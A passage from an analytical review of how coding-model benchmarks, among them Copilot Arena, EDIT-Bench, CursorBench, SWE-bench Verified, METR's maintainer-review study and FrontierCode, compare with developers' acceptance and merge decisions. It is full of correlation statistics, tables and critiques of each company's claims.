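Chi and colleagues compared this ranking with three offline benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) and found rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. The correlation was higher with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chat replies, at 0.62 for coding questions and 0.48 for all questions.

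With ten models at most, even a correlation of 0.62 falls just short of statistical significance, and an observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.69. The results don't fit well with a correlation as high as ByteDance's 0.96, but the true correlation could still be moderate.

Smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, tended to rank higher on the benchmarks than with users. The researchers suspect that these models had seen too many competition-style problems in training, which made up only 18% of what Copilot Arena's users were working on. The kind of task affected head-to-head win rates more than the programming language did. About 31% of the win rates changed by more than 16.6 percentage points between algorithm problems and work on websites and servers, while fewer than 7% changed that much between Python and other languages.

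### Position, speed and length

Users chose the top completion 86% of the time. Because the extension put the models in random order, this preference did not favour any model, but it made the models look more alike. In an extreme case, users would take the top completion automatically in 72% of votes and judge quality in the other 28%, choosing the top completion in half of those. DeepSeek Coder's 55% chance of beating GPT-4o mini would then mean that it won about 70% of the votes that depended on quality. The real effect is probably smaller, because users took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion, which is too long for an automatic choice.

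The extension waited for both completions before showing either, so a fast model gained no direct advantage. As at Meta, developers accepted completions less often when they waited longer. The researchers therefore paired faster models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. They also recalculated the models' strengths to adjust for speed and completion length. Longer completions won more often, but the adjustment changed the order of only some models in the middle of the table.

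Each model's result depended partly on the software that gave it instructions and processed its output. Several of the models had been trained to chat rather than to fill gaps in code, and they often repeated code that was already there. The researchers wrote new instructions and a program to trim the repeats. Without these changes, users' votes would largely have reflected formatting errors. On an offline test, the changes raised Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate from 7% to 49%.

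Votes are also a weaker measure than acceptance rate of whether developers wanted a suggestion at all. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, nearly 400 for every vote, and the ranking leaves out every pair that developers ignored. If one model returned nothing, the extension showed only the other model's completion, so a model got no credit for withholding an unwanted suggestion.

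### EDIT-Bench

Members of the same team later built an offline benchmark from real requests. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on edits that a developer requests in words after highlighting some code. The researchers collected 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted. They wrote tests for 109 of the requests, then translated these into other languages to make 540 problems. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest pass rate of the 40 models tested, 64.8%.

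The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.24 with Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of editing exercises, and 0.32 with SWE-bench, each across 17 models. Across 30 models, the correlation with coding votes on Chatbot Arena was 0.11. The paper reports a p-value of 0.01 for the Chatbot Arena correlation. This must be an error, because chance would produce a correlation at least that strong more than half the time.

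Weak correlations between benchmarks mean that they can't all predict acceptance well, but they don't show which one predicts it best. The extension also collected users' votes between pairs of edits, which could have been used to test EDIT-Bench directly, but the paper doesn't report whether those votes correlate with the scores.

The order of the models on EDIT-Bench also depends on what the client sends them. For seven leading models, the researchers varied the input:

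| Model | Code file only | With highlighted code and cursor position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5% | 52.8% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.54. Chance accounts for some of the reordering, since many of the scores are close and most of the problems are translations of one another. But a benchmark may still rank models differently from users if it gives the models a different kind of input than the users' editor does.

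### When users can reward speed

Copilot Arena held back the faster completion, but Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, deliberately lets speed influence votes. In Windsurf's Arena Mode, two agents work on the same request, and the developer can pick the first to finish without waiting for the other. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in a week, with several wins for smaller models. Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro also did better at low reasoning effort than at high.

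Cognition concludes that, for many tasks, the first answer was good enough or the slower one was not worth the wait. This conclusion favors the company's own product, a fast model called SWE-1.5 that did well in the votes. But if the finding is right, a benchmark that doesn't measure time will overrate slow models.

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Users' satisfaction ratings put Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in the opposite order from their benchmark results. The researchers combined these ratings with estimates from a model trained to predict them, which made their confidence intervals 40% narrower than those of a standard A/B test.

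### CursorBench

Cursor offers rival companies' models alongside its own, Composer, and has built an offline benchmark, CursorBench, to compare them. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the tasks come from Cursor engineers' sessions with coding agents. The median task description is 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines. On the public benchmarks Cursor compared it with, descriptions are three to eight times as long, but solutions change only 7 to 10 lines. In one CursorBench task, the agent receives a short complaint that an operation reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded, and has to trace the fault through server logs to a bug in a build tool.

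Cursor says public benchmark scores correlate only loosely with how useful models are in practice, partly because the benchmarks no longer separate strong models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%. The next table shows Cursor's results for ten models on CursorBench and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. The last column gives ratings from Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) for the five models it includes.

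| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Rating by Cognition's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 1,031 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1% | 74.8% | 959 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% | 1,098 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 68.3% | 1,011 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4% | 73.8% | 1,081 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | – |
| GLM-5 | 42.7% | 66.9% | – |
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | – |
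| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | – |

The top five models on SWE-bench Multilingual are within 3.1 points of each other, but the same five are spread over 15.5 points on CursorBench. A wider spread makes models easier to tell apart, but it does not show that developers notice the same differences. Across the five models that Cognition's users rated, the ratings have a rank correlation of −0.3 with CursorBench and 0.3 with SWE-bench Multilingual. Much of the disagreement with CursorBench comes from those users preferring both Claude models to all three OpenAI models. Five models are far too few to show which benchmark better predicts user ratings, and Cognition's users may rate faster models higher.

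### Cursor's comparison with online data

Cursor published its own evidence on 11 March 2026 in a blog post, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, where it describes its method as a "hybrid online-offline eval process". In *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, Heloir Yan (2026) reports that one chart compares offline scores with online metrics, and that CursorBench's ranking matches the online ranking more closely than public benchmarks do.

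Neither Yan nor *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), another commentary on the post, identifies the online measure. According to the second commentary, lower values are better. If so, the measure can't be an acceptance rate, and the chart does not directly test whether CursorBench predicts acceptance. The commentary's estimates of the chart's values are too unreliable for calculating a correlation. For example, it puts GLM-5 at about 49.3% on CursorBench, while Cursor's table gives 42.7%.

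Cursor also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. Composer 2 ranked second of ten on CursorBench but fifth among the models compared on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor trained it with the same kind of tools that CursorBench uses and aimed to match real Cursor sessions closely. Its CursorBench score may therefore reflect a real advantage for Cursor's customers, or a narrower one on tasks that resemble the work of Cursor's own engineers. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't run them to check, and the research group Epoch AI takes the CursorBench scores it publishes from Cursor's leaderboard.

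Cursor does publish results unflattering to its own model. In November 2026, it listed 81 combinations of model and reasoning effort on CursorBench 4.0, a newer version with longer tasks. Cursor's Composer 2.5 came 73rd with 27.7%, while the highest score was 57.8%. A model's rank depends heavily on its reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 24.6% at low effort and 41.7% at maximum effort. Cursor warns that small differences in score may not be meaningful.

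Nate Schmidt is the engineer who maintains Cursor's model evaluations. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that his team noticed that public benchmark scores and developers' reception of models "had stopped lining up". Schmidt is well placed to notice this because his job includes studying what makes developers switch models during a task. But the quoted words are Anthropic's paraphrase, and the post gives no data to support them. The post also promotes Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for setting a new high score on CursorBench.

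### Users who choose their own model

A model's acceptance rate can be misleading when developers choose which model to use. According to Anthropic, Schmidt's team uses Claude Fable 5 for the hardest problems and faster, lighter models for routine work. If many developers do this, the stronger model gets the tasks any model is most likely to fail.

Suppose a strong model and a cheap one each receive 100 tasks:

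| | Easy tasks accepted | Hard tasks accepted | Tasks received | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 60% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 66% |
| Cheap model | 85% | 40% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 76% |

The cheap model has the higher overall acceptance rate, although developers accept less of its work on both kinds of task. A benchmark that correctly ranked the strong model first would appear to be wrong.

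A model's popularity is also an unreliable measure of quality. Developers may choose a model because it is cheap, fast or the default in their editor. They may also choose it because they have read that it leads a benchmark. If so, the benchmark would predict popularity even if its tasks were unrelated to their work. Assigning models at random removes this choice, and hiding their names also prevents reputation from influencing the results.

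### Why distant models are easier to rank

Cognition's final ratings show that models are much easier to rank when their scores are far apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,098 points and Grok Code Fast 1 had 911. On the standard scale for such ratings, a 187-point lead means winning about 75% of votes. About 30 votes between the two models would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Opus 4.6 led its predecessor, Opus 4.5, by only 17 points, which means winning 52.4% of votes. The same chance of detecting that difference would require about 3,300 votes. The lead is also smaller than its margin of error of about 24 points.

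Benchmarks are also more likely to agree with each other when the models differ widely in ability. Across all ten models in Cursor's table, CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual have a rank correlation of 0.87, because both rank the same six models above the other four. Among the top six alone, the correlation is only 0.49, because a narrower range of ability weakens a correlation.

Rival models can be harder to rank than versions of one assistant in one respect, because their larger differences in speed and response length can outweigh a gain in correctness.

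## Coding agents, passing tests and mergeable code

A developer using a coding agent reads its work, asks for corrections, rewrites some lines, deletes others and commits the rest. In projects with code review, a maintainer then decides whether to merge the change. Acceptance could be measured at any of these steps, and the rate differs greatly depending on which one is used.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The developers worked in public repositories and had installed a tool that logs each session and records who wrote each committed line.

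| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions that a language model rated at least 50 out of 100 for success | 87.5% |
| Agent-written code that ended up in a commit | 59.4% |
| Prompts on which the user interrupted or pushed back (Claude Code only) | 50.2% |
| Sessions in which the agent wrote none of the committed code | 25.0% |

These results are compatible, because an agent can satisfy a user after several corrections, and a session that leaves no agent-written code may still have been useful. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, which a benchmark of code changes doesn't test.

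Users who keep more of an agent's code aren't necessarily getting better code. In sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed lines, 65.0% of its code survived, and a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. In sessions where the developer also wrote some of the committed lines, 55.9% of the agent's code survived, and the scanner found 0.15 per 1,000 lines. Baumann and colleagues say the higher survival could reflect less scrutiny by users.

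*AgentLogs* (2026) criticises the sample for leaning towards successful sessions, since developers had to opt in and commit the logs. The survival figure has also risen as the sample grew. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites 44% from an earlier release with 6,000 sessions. The rise to 59.4% isn't good evidence that agents improved, because the mix of developers and projects also changed.

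### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench Verified replaces all of these decisions with two sets of tests. Its problems come from bug reports and requests that projects have already resolved. The agent gets the code as it was before the fix but never sees the tests. The benchmark then applies the agent's patch, the set of changes it has written, and runs:

- **Fail-to-pass tests**, which failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved.
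- **Pass-to-pass tests**, which passed on the old code and should still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover.

The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets. The tests don't check whether the patch is readable, follows the project's conventions or changes more code than necessary.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a narrow set of problems. All come from 12 Python repositories, and nearly half come from one of them, the web framework Django. About 87% are bug fixes, and annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

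### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge such patches. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems and either accepted each one or requested changes. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

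Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of problems, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that, out of 100 problems, the models passed the tests on about 58, and maintainers would have merged about 23 of the patches, or 33 after the adjustment.

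The standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. This uncertainty alone would put the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's impossible to separate those projects' standards from the individual reviewer's. METR obtained similar results when it counted a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the gap does not come only from objections to final details.

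### Whether maintainers rank the models as the tests do

METR's figures also allow a rough check of the ranking, because METR estimated each model's time horizon under both standards. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model, in order of release | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by merge decision |
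|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The two time horizons have a rank correlation of about 0.46 across five models, which are too few to estimate a correlation well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both, but GPT-5 falls from second on one to a tie for last on the other. METR also warns that these horizons are unstable.

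The reasons for rejecting patches help explain the different orders. Maintainers said whether a patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them, but maintainers rejected them for poor quality, so the benchmark score rose while the merge rate barely moved. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, but little of this showed up in the test results. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

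METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. In SWE-chat's sessions, where users could object, work often continued after the agent's first attempt.

The review was artificial in other ways. Maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. They ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. But they may have recognised some human patches from their project's history, which could have made the agents look worse by raising the human baseline.

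### Whether merge rates improved

METR also found that benchmark scores rose faster than merge rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), but this difference is not significant at the usual threshold. The difference is 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) among models that led the field when released. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than scores. METR therefore calls the evidence that merge rates improve more slowly weak.

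The blog post Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* questions whether merge rates improved at all. It fits several trends to METR's data by leaving out one model, fitting the trend to the rest and predicting the missing merge rate. It repeats this for each model and averages the squared errors:

| Assumed trend | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
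| One step up, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| No change at all | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The flat line predicts best, and the post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. That is far too strong a conclusion from five models. With 95 problems and a merge rate of 25%, each model's rate has a standard error of about 4.4 points, or 6.5 after METR's adjustment. In data this noisy, a flat line can easily predict better than a sloping one even if the true rate is rising. Leaving out the first or last model also puts the sloping line at a disadvantage, because the line must then extend beyond the remaining data.

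Readers of a copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong objected that the sample mixes companies' flagship models with smaller ones. They also pointed out that it stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers considered a clear advance. All of METR's agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Entropic Thoughts concedes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models, so we shouldn't assume that the size of the gap or the flat trend holds for the agents of late 2026.

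### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found valid patches for only one problem. Correcting for this hardly changed the results, but METR had not chosen the 31 patches at random.

OpenAI found more flawed tests when it looked at harder problems. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10%.

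In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

Such flaws favour a model that has memorised the original solution, because it can supply the missing name. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the model recalled a required parameter from Django's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

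OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a review with AI agents found 200. Some had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass. By then the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

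### FrontierCode

Cognition, whose users' votes on rival models were covered in the previous section, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also listed the criteria a patch must meet and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed them.

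A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, if blockers carry 60% of the weight and style criteria carry 40%, a patch that meets every blocker and half of the style criteria scores 80%.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of a longer warning and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had decided that this flaw should block a merge.

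FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. Maintainers don't always require this. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged fixes that agents had written for slow code, and in 17 of 28 cases the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. FrontierCode can therefore be stricter than the maintainers whose merge decisions it is meant to imitate.

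Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. It gives scores for models from 2026:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

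Cognition's own model, SWE-2, came third of these six on the older version and last on the newer one. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised the 50.0% as evidence that the model was close to the best available. Its weakness on harder tasks was already visible there, as it scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4 while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. The fall could mean that SWE-2 handles large changes badly or that its training suited the older benchmark. Either way, a customer choosing by "mergeability" would have seen different rankings depending on the version of the test.

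Like CursorBench, FrontierCode is private and comes from a company that sells one of the models it ranks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard. Lu and colleagues claim, based on their own analysis, that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. They do not compare FrontierCode scores with merge decisions on the same patches, a comparison needed to show that the benchmark predicts merging.

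### Merge rates on GitHub

Agents now open so many pull requests that researchers can observe merge decisions directly. Many researchers use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from five agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and left the rest open.

| Agent | Merged | Median time to a decision |
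|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | Under 1 hour |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

The table does not rank the agents by ability, partly because they do different work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) counts the fixes in the same dataset. Together, the two papers' figures imply that fixes made up 20% of Codex's 21,799 requests and 32% of the other agents'.

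The mix of tasks doesn't explain the whole difference. Even for documentation, the merge rate was 71% for Devin and 61% for Copilot, well below the overall 84%. But a documentation change can be a spelling correction or a new manual, so tasks in the same broad category aren't necessarily comparable.

Projects also have different standards. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) included only repositories with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. These projects merged 61% of the pull requests they had decided on, compared with 77% in the broader dataset. An agent that people mostly use on small personal projects will therefore tend to have a higher merge rate than one used on large, popular ones.

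The user's habits and the product's design determine which work becomes a pull request. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, and each produces 60 results good enough to merge. The first opens a pull request for every task, so its merge rate is 60%. The second shows its work to the user before opening a pull request, and the user discards 30 of the bad results, so its merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%. The quick decisions on Codex's pull requests would be consistent with this kind of earlier check, since a user who has already reviewed the code can merge it at once, but they could also be due to easy tasks or light review.

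Statistical adjustment can change the order of the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses a mixed model, which can allow for differences between groups of requests, and estimates a merge probability of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex. Codex came first in the unadjusted figures. Some of the reversal may come from a different selection of requests, and no adjustment can remove unrecorded differences, such as how carefully a user described the task.

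Comparing pull requests from the same projects and people removes more of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same developers wrote themselves. The developers may still have given Claude different tasks from the ones they kept, and only random assignment would rule that out.

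A merged change can also be useless. In *Merged, Not Measured*, only 18 of 30 merged performance fixes delivered the required improvement, and nine had no significant effect or made the code slower. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Codex also has a higher merge rate than Devin, but both differences would also appear if Codex were given easier tasks. Studies of how long agents' code survives after merging disagree, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) notes that they also measure survival differently, for example by following the code for different lengths of time.

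### Evaluators trained on what users kept

Some researchers use these outcomes to train a critic, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether it succeeded. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic trained on benchmark results could predict outcomes in real use of OpenHands, an open-source agent.

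The researchers measured success by whether the project merged the pull request and by how much of the agent's code survived in the final change. A merge is a crude measure because several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and the user may have replaced the agent's code before the merge. Survival is calculated separately for each piece of work, but the researchers could do this for only 4% of about 152,000 pieces.

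A critic's score here is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for survival. The best version whose training included real outcomes scored 0.69 for survival.

The researchers conclude that passing tests is misaligned with real outcomes. However, their benchmark-trained critic was also poor at judging benchmark work. When it chose among eight attempts at a SWE-bench problem, it picked a successful one 45.6% of the time, while a random choice succeeded 57.9% of the time. Its failure on real work may therefore be due more to the critic than to the benchmark.

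Comparing agents' behaviour avoids that problem. On benchmarks, faults such as incomplete work and insufficient testing lowered the chance of success by 15 to 21 percentage points. In real use, the same faults generally went with fewer merges and less surviving code, but the effects were smaller and less certain. Noise in the real-use outcomes would also weaken the relation, so the difference does not prove that these faults matter less to users than to test results.
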